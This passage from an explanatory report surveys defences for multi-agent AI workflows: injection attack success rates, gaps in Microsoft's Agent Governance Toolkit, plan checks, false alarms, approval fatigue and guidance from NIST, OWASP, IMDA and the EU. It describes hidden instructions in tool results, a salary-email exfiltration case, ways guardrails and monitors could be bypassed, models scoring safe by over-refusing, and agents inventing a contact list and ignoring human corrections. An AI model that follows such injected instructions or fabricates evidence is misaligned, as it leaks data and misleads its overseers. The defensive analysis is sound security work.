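The choice of model made as much difference as some of the defences. Weighted by the number of cases, 14.0% of multi-agent attacks succeeded against unguarded GPT-5.6-Terra and 38.0% against unguarded Grok-4.3. With full MAS-Guard, the rate for Grok-4.3 fell to 13.6%, about the same as for GPT-5.6-Terra with no defence.

However, a more capable model is not always safer. An and colleagues compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and a small Qwen model on ACIArena, and GPT-4o mini resisted attacks best. The stronger models did worse on attacks meant to disrupt a task. All three models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the lack of a simple link between ability and resistance.

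Kavathekar and colleagues tested no defences, but they varied how the agents worked together. Instructions hidden in tool results succeeded in 27% of cases when an orchestrator directed the agents, and in 56% when the agents took turns. The orchestrator gave much less protection against attacks in the user's own message, which succeeded in 81% of cases. An orchestrator acts on the user's request, so it is less likely to reject a malicious instruction in it.

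The ten models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. Some teams looked safe because they refused so often, which largely explains why Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety scores in CrewAI.

### What the tests leave uncertain

MAS-Guard's charters gave it an advantage over most of the methods it was tested against. Kachuee and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol write the charters from each benchmark's documentation and from sample cases that were not in the final test. For ACIArena, the rules prohibited the kinds of behaviour that the benchmark's attacks are designed to cause. For AgentLeak, a program filled in the permitted and forbidden fields for every case. A company can also write rules for its own workflow, but it will not know the attacks as well in advance.

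Sandwich gives a rough idea of how much this knowledge helps. Its reminder named many of the same kinds of behaviour as the ACIArena charters, but it had no control plane. On ACIArena, Sandwich achieved 70% of MAS-Guard's reduction with GPT-5.6-Terra, 58% with Muse-Glimmer-30B and 25% with Grok-4.3. Part of MAS-Guard's success there may therefore come from the charters naming the behaviour to look for.

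Other differences also favoured MAS-Guard. Its semantic checks used a model with 26 billion parameters, while the two AgentDoG models had 4 billion each. Kachuee and colleagues also switched off part of LlamaFirewall's code scanner, because many benchmark texts were not code. These choices are reasonable, but they make it harder to tell whether a better design or a larger model produced the result.

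The most serious gap is that both main evaluations used attacks fixed in advance, so no attacker could study a block and try again. Xie and colleagues place attackers who adapt outside the scope of their study. Kachuee and colleagues warn that someone could use MAS-Guard's feedback to develop stronger attacks, which is partly why they withheld the exact prompts of its local guardrails.

Attackers who adapt would probably weaken semantic checks most, and these checks provided nearly all of the protection in MAS-Guard's system layer. With semantic checks alone, 5.5% of multi-agent attacks succeeded, compared with 13.3% for deterministic checks alone. An and colleagues, whose own defence relies on a model's judgement, describe such defences as inherently fragile. An operator who expects persistent attackers should therefore give more weight than these scores alone suggest to controls that do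 not depend on wording, such as FIDES's labels or an address check in ordinary code.

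## What does workflow governance miss, and what does it cost?

An attacker can't get around a rule in ordinary code by rewording a message, but the rule covers only what its author thought to include. Microsoft publishes a list of what its Agent Governance Toolkit doesn't cover. The best-known item is a sequence of actions that are each permitted but together cause harm, such as reading a customer list and then posting it in a public channel, but several others matter just as much to someone running a workflow.

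### What the toolkit leaves out

The toolkit controls actions but does not check whether content is true. If the database agent returns last year's headcount, the notification agent may email it, because the rules permit both actions. Microsoft says the toolkit also does not check where a retrieved document came from or whether it is current. A May 2026 release added limits on who may retrieve a document, but these do not make an old document more accurate.

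The audit log shows what an agent tried to do and whether the rules allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. In the salary email example, the log shows that the send call passed the policy check, but the operator has to check the email service to find out whether the message was delivered to the outsider. Microsoft advises developers to validate results in their own code and is working on checks that run after an action.

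Another gap is that an agent may keep an access token after finishing the task it was issued for. Someone who hijacks the agent during its next task then gets the token too. The toolkit doesn't track or revoke such tokens, so Microsoft recommends short-lived ones from a separate service.

If a developer adds the toolkit to a program but forgets to load any policy files, the toolkit allows every action, and the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". For production, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies any action not explicitly permitted.

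A correctly installed control may still do less than its name suggests. According to Microsoft's *Releases*, the toolkit's privilege levels were "stubs", or placeholder code, until version 3.6 in May 2026. Microsoft had launched the toolkit at the start of April, so for more than a month operators could have relied on boundaries the software did not enforce. The simplest protection is to try a forbidden action after each update and see whether the toolkit stops it.

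### Has Microsoft closed the sequence gap?

Microsoft said it was building two remedies: policies that evaluate sequences of actions, and a way for agents to declare a plan that the policy engine then checks. The toolkit added plan checks in version 3.5 on 8 May 2026. According to *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026), an agent lists the actions it intends to take, a person or program approves the list, and the toolkit compares each later action with it. An orchestrator can pass part of its plan to another agent, which cannot act outside that part.

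The developer chooses what happens when an agent departs from its plan. The toolkit can deny the action, only log it, or apply a "soft block", which lets the action proceed but lowers the agent's trust score and raises an alert. A soft block would therefore not stop the salary email.

A plan check might miss the salary email. The approved plan for the office workflow would include reading the database and sending an email, and the attack consists of those same two steps. The check helps only if the plan also specifies details such as the recipient. Siddique's example similarly limits approved transfers to a maximum of 1,000.

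The same release introduced limits on agents' combined totals. In Siddique's example, three agents make 40, 35 and 30 calls to a service within a minute. Each total looks modest, but the combined 105 calls exceed a shared limit of 100, so the toolkit slows the agents down. A similar limit on refunds could catch a series of small refunds to the same customer, but it would not catch the salary attack, which needs only one query and one email.

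Release notes up to version 4.1, published on 9 June 2026, list no policies on sequences of actions, and Rubinlake still listed this gap as a disadvantage of the toolkit after version 4.0. The policy layer for version 5.0 partly fills the gap. According to Microsoft, it can compare the labels on data with the clearance of the tool about to receive them, much as FIDES does. A company can now write a rule against posting the customer list, but its own program still has to keep track of the labels.

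### What MAS-Guard takes for granted

MAS-Guard can catch some of these sequences because its decisions can use earlier events. But Kachuee and colleagues assume that the software connecting the agents is trustworthy and that MAS-Guard can observe and intercept what passes through it. They exclude attacks on that software, on the operating system, and on message channels that bypass the checks. If the notification agent could also reach the database through a forgotten network connection, MAS-Guard would have no event to check. Kachuee and colleagues therefore say that network security, sandboxing and ordinary access control are also necessary.

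They also assume that the charters are right. An incomplete charter leaves harmful behaviour unrestricted, and an overly strict one blocks legitimate work such as the payroll email. Either mistake would affect every run until someone corrected it.

For opaque agents, the control plane can inspect only the messages. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* argues that a company buying such an agent receives a description of what it can do and some claims about how it behaves, but no evidence of how the supplier produces that behaviour. A contract with the supplier may therefore matter more than another check on the messages.

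### The risk of a single control point

Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town showed that a dishonest host can do damage through a central control plane, and an honest host can do similar damage by accident. The control plane holds the agents' identities, the permitted routes and the rules. A mistake there does more damage than a faulty filter on a single agent because it can affect every workflow that depends on the control plane.

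The toolkit has had flaws of this kind. Version 4.0, released on 1 June 2026, fixed authorization bypasses in its core and in the interface that executes actions. It also stopped the software from automatically trusting unknown identities. Microsoft does not say whether anyone exploited these flaws. Finding and fixing them is a good sign, but an attacker who found one first would not have needed to deceive any agent.

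The control plane can also become unavailable. If it works 99.9% of the time, it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The operator must decide whether agents stop during that time or continue without checks. Stopping is safer when agents send emails or make payments, but it means that a fault in one component halts all of the company's agents.

Semantic checks can also fail together. MAS-Guard's semantic checks all use the same model, so a disguised instruction that gets past it in the query result (event 4) may also get past it when the orchestrator repeats the instruction in event 6. Three checks that share a weakness protect less than three independent checks would. An operator who puts the same guardrail on every agent has the same problem.

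### A guarantee for one decision

Some controls come with a proof. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, prove that a language model cannot skip a mandatory human approval when a company takes on new staff. The model chooses one of three levels of scrutiny for each new employee: standard, enhanced or human approval. Ordinary code then computes:

final level = max(m, r)

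Here m is the model's choice, r is the minimum that company policy requires, and max selects the stricter of the two. If the model's answer is invalid, the code uses the policy's answer. The policy requires human approval for anyone with high data access who is also a manager, an executive or a contractor.

Pacella and colleagues tested this on 166 synthetic employee profiles from a contact-centre company, 43 of which required approval. They used two small language models and did not tell either one the policy.

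| Model | Required approvals requested | Needless approvals requested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 without the rule | 0 of 43 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 with the rule | 43 of 43 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 without the rule | 43 of 43 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 with the rule | 43 of 43 | 8 |

Without the rule, Qwen2.5 put all 43 sensitive cases in the enhanced category, one level too low. It was still 74% accurate overall at deciding whether to require approval, because most employees did not need approval. An operator watching only the accuracy could have missed these errors.

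Pacella and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect results with the rule follow from the formula, and that code could make this particular decision without a model. The useful finding is how badly a plausible-looking model can do when nothing enforces the policy.

The proof covers only this decision, not the steps before or after it. Suppose a contractor will have high data access, but someone enters "medium" in the record. "Medium" is a valid entry, so the record passes the format check. The rule then requires only enhanced scrutiny, and the contractor gets an account without human approval. Or suppose the record is right and a manager approves the account, but the software that creates it assigns the wrong access group. In both cases the rule works correctly, but the contractor has access that nobody approved.

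A local guarantee has the form "if the input satisfies A, the output satisfies B". Two guarantees combine only if the first step's B ensures the next step's A. The onboarding rule depends on a true record and a correct policy, and no earlier step ensures either. If 98% of records were right and the software then assigned the right access 97% of the time, about 95% of cases would end correctly (0.98 × 0.97, assuming independent errors), even if the rule applied between those two steps never failed.

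The office workflow has the same problem. A signature can prove that the orchestrator wrote event 6, and an address check can prove that event 7 goes to the person the user named. Both checks would still pass if the email contained the wrong department's figures.

### False alarms across thirty checks

Adding checks at every step narrows these gaps, but each check can also interrupt legitimate work. Suppose the operator runs three checks on each of the ten events in the office workflow, 30 in all, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. If the errors are independent, the share of clean runs with at least one false alarm is:

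1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

If any alarm interrupts a run, and one of 1,000 daily runs is an attack, the operator would see about 260 clean runs interrupted each day and at most one attack caught.

The share of clean runs interrupted depends heavily on how much the checks' false alarms overlap. With 30 checks, it would be 1% if all the false alarms fell on the same runs and 30% if no two checks ever raised one on the same run. Checks that use the same model probably fall somewhere in between, but the overlap that reduces interruptions also makes them more likely to miss the same attacks.

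Each independent check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.17% to keep interruptions to 5% of clean runs. Removing checks that add little protection may be a better way to reach 5% than raising every threshold.

This calculation doesn't fit deterministic checks well, because their mistakes are not random. A rule with a missing exception blocks the same legitimate task every time, so the operator is likely to notice the problem and can fix it permanently.

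The 26% is an illustration, and a well-designed system can do better, as MAS-Guard's small effect on harmless tasks suggests.

### Time and tokens

Rules in ordinary code run very fast. Siddique puts the toolkit's overhead at less than 0.1 milliseconds per action. That figure covers only the evaluation of a rule, which is the full delay for a single agent running in a single process. Microsoft lists further delays for agents that exchange messages across a network.

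| Step | Typical time | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a rule | Under 0.1 ms | Every action |
| Looking up a trust score | Under 1 ms | Messages between agents |
| Verifying a signature | 1–3 ms | Messages between agents |
| Network round trip | 1–10 ms | Agents on different machines |
| First contact | 10–50 ms | The first message between two agents |

Microsoft estimates that governance adds 5 to 50 milliseconds overall to each interaction between agents. The four messages between agents in the office workflow would take between 0.02 and 0.2 seconds longer, which a user would hardly notice in a task that takes a language model many seconds. The onboarding rule also adds little time. It adds no model calls, and Pacella and colleagues found that the models' own work took nearly all of the 52 to 66 seconds needed to process an employee.

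Checks that use a language model take far longer. MAS-Guard would run at least one on every event in the office workflow. If each took 0.45 seconds, the upper end of the range that *DreamGuard* measured for Llama Guard 4, ten in a row would add 4.5 seconds.

Xie and colleagues measured how their lineage layer affects token use and running time. The table gives averages for runs that ended with a usable, uninfected result. The last column estimates the tokens used per successful run when failed runs are included. It divides the average tokens by the share of runs that succeeded, assuming that a failed run uses as many tokens as a successful one.

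| Defence | Tokens per successful run | Seconds per successful run | Estimated tokens per success, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 12,749 | 92 | 40,000 |
| Control-flow rules | 13,323 | 65 | 80,000 |
| AGrail | 19,902 | 99 | 180,000 |
| Lineage layer, Speed | 21,227 | 150 | 24,000 |
| Lineage layer, Balanced | 30,844 | 180 | 34,000 |
| Lineage layer, Strict | 57,610 | 218 | 62,000 |

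Self-review and the control-flow rules use the fewest tokens per run, but Speed mode uses the fewest per successful run because most of its runs succeed. Strict mode uses 2.7 times as many tokens per successful run as Speed mode, and its success rate is only about five percentage points higher. It therefore makes sense mainly where a wrong result would have serious consequences.

But all of these runs contained a planted false claim. Most runs in ordinary traffic are clean, so the better comparison there is with no defence. In a separate test, an undefended run used 7,365 tokens and took 41 seconds. By that rough comparison, Speed mode uses nearly three times as many tokens and Strict mode almost eight times as many. The layer's overhead also varied little with how persuasive the planted claim was, so an operator should expect most of it on clean runs too.

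Balanced mode verifies uncertain claims only when they come from a hub, so its token use depends on the topology. With plain false claims, it used about the same number of tokens as Speed mode in AutoGen's mesh (29,200), which has no hub. In LangGraph's star, it used nearly as many as Strict mode (35,900 compared with 37,100). Running the layer in the background would remove the delay, but a false claim could then spread before the layer rejected it.

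### The work of writing and maintaining rules

Microsoft (2026) designed its toolkit to attach to points that frameworks already provide, such as Google's plugins, so developers do not have to rewrite their agents. Someone still has to decide what each agent is allowed to do, which may be harder than installing the software.

That work grows with the number of agents. The office workflow has 30 possible one-way routes, but with 20 participants it would have 380. Banning unlisted routes by default means that nobody has to list every one, but each new agent still needs a charter and a decision about whom it may contact. A language model can write the first draft, as GPT-5.6-Sol did for the MAS-Guard tests, but Kachuee and colleagues say that developers must own, vet and maintain the rules, because only they know which workflows are legitimate and which data is sensitive.

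Rules can also go out of date without anyone changing them. In May 2026, the toolkit gave Python agents identities beginning with "did:mesh" and TypeScript agents identities beginning with "did:agentmesh". A rule for the first prefix did not apply to the second, so a company's existing ban might not have covered a TypeScript agent it added later. Microsoft's automatic check of policy files detects missing fields and invalid operators, but it could not detect this mistake because the rule is correctly written but covers too few agents.

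Updates add more work. Version 4.0 merged 45 Python packages into five and broke compatibility with earlier versions. Pacella and colleagues' design makes a policy easier to change by keeping it in one versioned function outside the model's prompt. A compliance officer's change applies from the next decision, without retraining the model or rewriting its instructions. If several rules apply, the system applies the strictest. This settles conflicts automatically, but each added rule can make the system stricter.

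Measured figures for this labour are hard to find. Companies should probably budget for it as they do for maintaining software, since a policy needs an owner, tests and a review whenever the workflow changes.

### Approval fatigue

Human approval shifts some of the work from computers to people. If each of the 260 daily false alarms in the earlier example took a reviewer one minute, reviewing them would take more than four hours a day. A reviewer who has just approved 200 harmless requests may also read the next one less carefully, a problem known as approval fatigue.

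The available evidence measures the number of approval requests, not the fatigue of the people who review them. In the onboarding study, the guarded Llama 3.1 requested 51 approvals, eight of them needless. The rule can only raise the level of scrutiny, so it cannot remove the model's needless requests. Waghmare and Sufi's rule for outgoing calls would have produced about 1.6 requests per harmless run, a much heavier burden for anyone supervising agents all day.

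Neither study tested whether reviewers kept reading carefully. Pacella and colleagues cite research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation even when it is wrong. They suggest showing reviewers when policy has overridden the model, so that they don't give too much weight to a confident explanation for a lower level of scrutiny. That seems sensible, but they did not test it on reviewers.

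An operator can at least measure the problem by inserting a few requests that a careful reviewer should reject, with their actions disabled, and counting how many the reviewer approves. If the reviewer approves a larger share of these test requests as the total number of requests grows, requiring more approvals will not make the workflow safer.

### The case for fewer agents and fewer checks

Some developers would avoid most of these costs by using fewer agents, and good evidence supports this approach. Xie and colleagues cite the MAST study by Cemri and colleagues as finding that chaining agents often improves reliability only a little. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents did almost no better on average than single agents.

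One agent with both tools would probably handle the office task well. Removing the four messages between agents would cut the task from ten events to six. With three checks on each event, the share of clean runs with a false alarm would fall from 26% to 17%. The agent's history would also contain both the query and the email, so a rule against sending external emails after reading confidential data would not need a record shared between agents.

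The drawback is that an instruction hidden in the database would now reach an agent that can send email itself. Separate agents keep those permissions apart, but this adds little security unless something checks the messages between them. In the salary attack, an unchecked orchestrator passed the attacker's request from one agent to the other.

Others would keep the agents but check only the actions with outside effects. In the office workflow, a single function could compare the address with the one the user supplied and scan the email for personal data. If the address comparison never blocks a legitimate email and the scan has a 1% false-alarm rate, the function interrupts about 1% of clean runs. Microsoft warns that its full toolkit may be "overkill" for simple uses, and lets developers install the policy engine without the identity system or the trust scores.

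This approach is right when a workflow has few consequential actions and each one passes through a function that the operator controls and that has access to the information needed to judge the action. Many internal assistants that search documents and draft replies meet these conditions. Mistakes before the final action then waste some computation but do little other harm.

Checking the final action works less well when that action looks normal, as with an email that contains last year's headcount. It also fails when the harm happens inside the workflow. At the bank with an information barrier between its advisory and trading sides, a check on the trading agent's orders would come too late, because the agent would already have read about the deal.

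## What do standards and governments ask of a chain of agents?

An operator who uses only a few checks may still have to justify that choice to a customer, an auditor or a regulator. Governments and industry bodies now distinguish several interacting agents from a single agent, and they generally hold the company that deploys the agents responsible for them. But most of what they have published is advice, and some of it is unfinished.

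The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that many organisations already use. NIST plans to adapt it to AI through "overlays", which select controls from the catalogue and adjust them for one type of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes single-agent and multi-agent systems separately. The two descriptions are nearly identical, except that the multi-agent one adds that agents "coordinate actions".

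NIST has not yet turned that difference into controls. As of 20 October 2026, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed no draft for either kind of agent system, only a January outline for predictive AI. (The project was renamed after a September executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) A company can apply the ordinary SP 800-53 catalogue to its agents, but a vendor cannot yet truthfully claim to meet NIST's multi-agent overlay.

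### OWASP's ten risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced a list for agents in December 2025. The names in this table are OWASP's, and the other columns are an interpretation.

| No. | OWASP's name | What a guardrail on one model can do | What else the workflow needs |
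|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent Goal Hijack | Detect some hidden instructions | A comparison of each action with the user's request |
| 2 | Tool Misuse | Check the arguments of a call | Rules on sequences and totals |
| 3 | Identity & Privilege Abuse | Little | Separate identities and permissions |
| 4 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Little | A register of approved agents and tools |
| 5 | Unexpected Code Execution | Scan code before it runs | An isolated place to run it |
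| 6 | Memory & Context Poisoning | Screen text before an agent stores it | A record of who wrote each entry |
| 7 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Screen the messages that reach it | Signed messages and fixed routes |
| 8 | Cascading Failures | Catch an error if the text looks harmful | Checks on claims, circuit breakers, rollback |
| 9 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Little | Approval requests that show where data came from |
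| 10 | Rogue Agents | Flag some harmful actions | Monitoring over time and a way to stop the agent |

Entries 7 and 8 concern groups of agents most directly. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises entry 7 as messages being spoofed, intercepted or manipulated because authentication or integrity checks are weak. Signed messages would address much of that, but not the salary email or the oversharing in the AgentLeak tests, because the senders in both cases were genuine.

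Microsoft describes entry 8 as a single fault that spreads across agents, tools and workflows until it affects the whole system. According to SC Media, a trade publication, the symptoms OWASP lists include the fault spreading rapidly and crossing from one customer's system to another's. A filter on one model could not observe either symptom.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues present the list as a response to real incidents, and their announcement names an incident for six of the ten entries, but none for entries 7 and 8. This may only mean that few companies run systems where such failures could occur. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on talks with companies, that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026, apart from coding assistants that start their own worker agents. Where companies did use several agents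 with customers, one agent typically passed the whole conversation to the next and stopped, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

### Messages, identities and shutdown

Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote their report for Australia's industry department, which published it on 10 August 2026. The report offers a choice of controls without prescribing any. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is also guidance. Version 1.5, released in May, incorporated feedback from more than 60 companies and added a section on multi-agent risks.

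IMDA counts guardrails among an agent's basic controls, alongside access limits and human approval. It prefers deterministic checks for higher-risk actions and considers model-based checks most effective for risks that fixed rules cannot define, such as harmful content. A guardrail on a single model would therefore meet part of IMDA's advice, but IMDA also wants agents to exchange structured data instead of free text and to have limited access to shared memory.

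Reid and colleagues explain structured messages with an example in which a contractor asks a company chatbot to book a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a sentence, and the agent assumes that the traveller is an executive based at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, the booking agent finds the fields for airport and cabin class empty and stops to ask. Someone still has to check whether the completed fields are right.

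Another of their examples comes from a public experiment in which agents shared files and a group chat. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file named like an export of the list, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. A content filter would have had no harmful text to flag, but a record of who created the file, and from what source, might have exposed the mistake. The agents ran on models from different companies, so mixing models did not prevent the mistake.

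Both documents also call for agent identities, which a content filter cannot supply. IMDA wants every agent to have its own verifiable identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and wants the log to show on whose behalf the agent acted. If the notification agent works for Ann in one run and Bob in the next, its name alone does not show who asked for the salary email. Reid and colleagues want separate identities even for copies of the same agent. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems work poorly when an agent serves several users with different permissions or starts other agents.

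Identity also matters when one agent asks another to do something it is not allowed to do itself. Reid and colleagues recommend that the receiving agent recheck the authority behind each sensitive action, because a request from another agent does not prove that anyone authorised it. They also recommend that shutting down an agent should stop every agent it started, with time limits as a backup. A guardrail that halts only the orchestrator could leave its workers running.

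IMDA recommends testing agents individually and together, and reviewing changes because a small change to one agent can affect the others. In one of its case studies, the consultancy Knovel tested whether a property company's agents respected employees' access rights. The testers used seven accounts across four areas of the business. From restricted accounts, they asked increasingly indirect questions about the other areas, then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. Testing a filter alone would not have shown whether the agents respected access rights, because some employees are allowed to see a hotel's quarterly revenue and others are not.

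### When several companies supply the parts

Suppose one company supplies the model in the office workflow, another the notification agent and a third the email service. Under IMDA's framework, the company that deploys the workflow remains accountable for what the agents do. That company should use contracts to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and ask suppliers for features such as separate agent identities and logs of tool calls. If a supplier cannot provide these features, IMDA advises the company to consider another product or give the agent less sensitive data.

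The drug maker MSD goes further in another of IMDA's case studies. By default, it confines agents built into a supplier's software to that supplier's own products. The supplier may have tested its agent thoroughly within those products, but probably not with other systems.

Companies cannot always identify a culprit from logs. For example, two messages may each be harmless but reveal an employee's salary when combined. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and advise companies to assign accountability to roles in advance. According to IMDA, PwC Singapore did this for three agents that draft reports. One person is accountable for whether the use is appropriate, a technical team is accountable for design and monitoring, and the staff who use a draft are accountable for checking it.

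A buyer can still control a workflow that includes an agent from a vendor. Reid and colleagues consider the buyer and vendor to be deploying that agent jointly, and use the term "singular governance" as long as one organisation has authority over the whole system. Governance is no longer singular when a customer or supplier brings its own agent, perhaps without announcing it.

In a summary with the same title, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) says that if the companies know each other, they can agree on conditions for taking part, such as testing and disclosure, and share systems for identity and monitoring. The department compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because two national regulators work within a common framework.

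On the open internet there may be no such agreement. An organisation can restrict its agent tightly, or let it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards, but the department notes that the infrastructure for verifying this is not widely established. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) advises Australian businesses to assume that an anonymous agent might attack or manipulate theirs, and to limit what their own agents can reach. An injection filter is useful because every incoming message is untrusted, but it cannot detect whether five agents recommending the same seller belong to five companies or to the seller.

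### Providers and deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act is binding law, unlike the guidance from Singapore and Australia. It has no separate category for groups of agents, and its duties depend mainly on a system's purpose and a company's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A company that builds a workflow for its own use can be both provider and deployer.

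The heaviest duties apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as filtering job applications. Emailing department statistics probably would not qualify. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, so companies need to check which dates now apply.

For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, document the system, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A guardrail could help the provider meet the accuracy and security requirements. It could not meet the logging and oversight requirements if it checked only the first request and the final answer, because the reason an applicant was rejected, for example, might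 be in a message between two agents.

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one. So does a company that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. Someone who connects a general-purpose research agent to a scoring agent and uses the pair to rank applicants may therefore become a provider without training a model.

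The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If a component is an opaque agent, that agreement may be the only way to get logs of its inner steps. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, so a provider that relies on such a tool has to examine it without an agreement.

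### How a product scores ten out of ten

Vendors use these lists to compare products. Microsoft gives its Agent Governance Toolkit 10 out of 10 on the OWASP list, NeMo Guardrails about 2 and Guardrails AI about 1. Microsoft has a conflict of interest, since it chose the scoring rule, applied it and makes the top-scoring product. It does disclose that the rivals' scores are approximate and based on a review of their documentation in early 2026.

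Microsoft's rule is that a product covers a risk only if it addresses the root cause, and partial coverage does not count. But Microsoft uses a much easier standard to explain its own toolkit's score of 10 out of 10. It says the score means that "mitigation components exist" for every category, not that the toolkit eliminates every risk. In the same note, Microsoft lists prompt injection into an agent's reasoning as a known gap. The toolkit still gets credit for covering goal hijacking, a risk that Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate with hidden prompts.

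NeMo's score does not follow the rule either. Microsoft credits it with output filtering and partial coverage of goal hijacking, which should count as one category instead of two. However, NVIDIA has since added checks on tool calls, which would count towards tool misuse if having a component were enough for NeMo as well.

The categories themselves also differ from OWASP's. These are the main changes:

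| No. | OWASP's name | Name in Microsoft's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tool Misuse | Excessive Capabilities |
| 4 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Uncontrolled Code Execution |
| 5 | Unexpected Code Execution | Insecure Output Handling |
| 9 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Human-Agent Trust Deficit |

Microsoft's version of the list omits supply chains, moves code execution up one place and adds output handling, which is not one of OWASP's ten agent risks. The comparison therefore supports a score of at most 9 on OWASP's actual list, although the toolkit has supply-chain features such as signed plugins. NeMo gets more than partial credit only for output handling, the added category. Microsoft's page on the OWASP risks uses the correct names, so the mismatch looks like a mistake in this document.

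The change to entry 9 nearly reverses its meaning. OWASP is concerned with people who trust an agent too much and approve a harmful action because the explanation sounds convincing. The new wording, "trust deficit", suggests that they trust it too little. Microsoft claims to cover the entry through audit trails. These might reassure a sceptical user, but they would show an over-trusting user the mistake only after the email had been sent.

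Microsoft has also scored the toolkit against NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a more general guide to managing AI risks. Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) — Alignment Assessment* (2026) rates 12 of 19 items as fully addressed and the other seven as partly addressed, and clearly states that it is a self-assessment, not an audit. One of the 12 items requires accountability structures, and Microsoft cites tamper-evident logs and a method for dividing blame among agents as evidence. Those features can help show which agent caused the salary email, but people still have to decide who is accountable for it.
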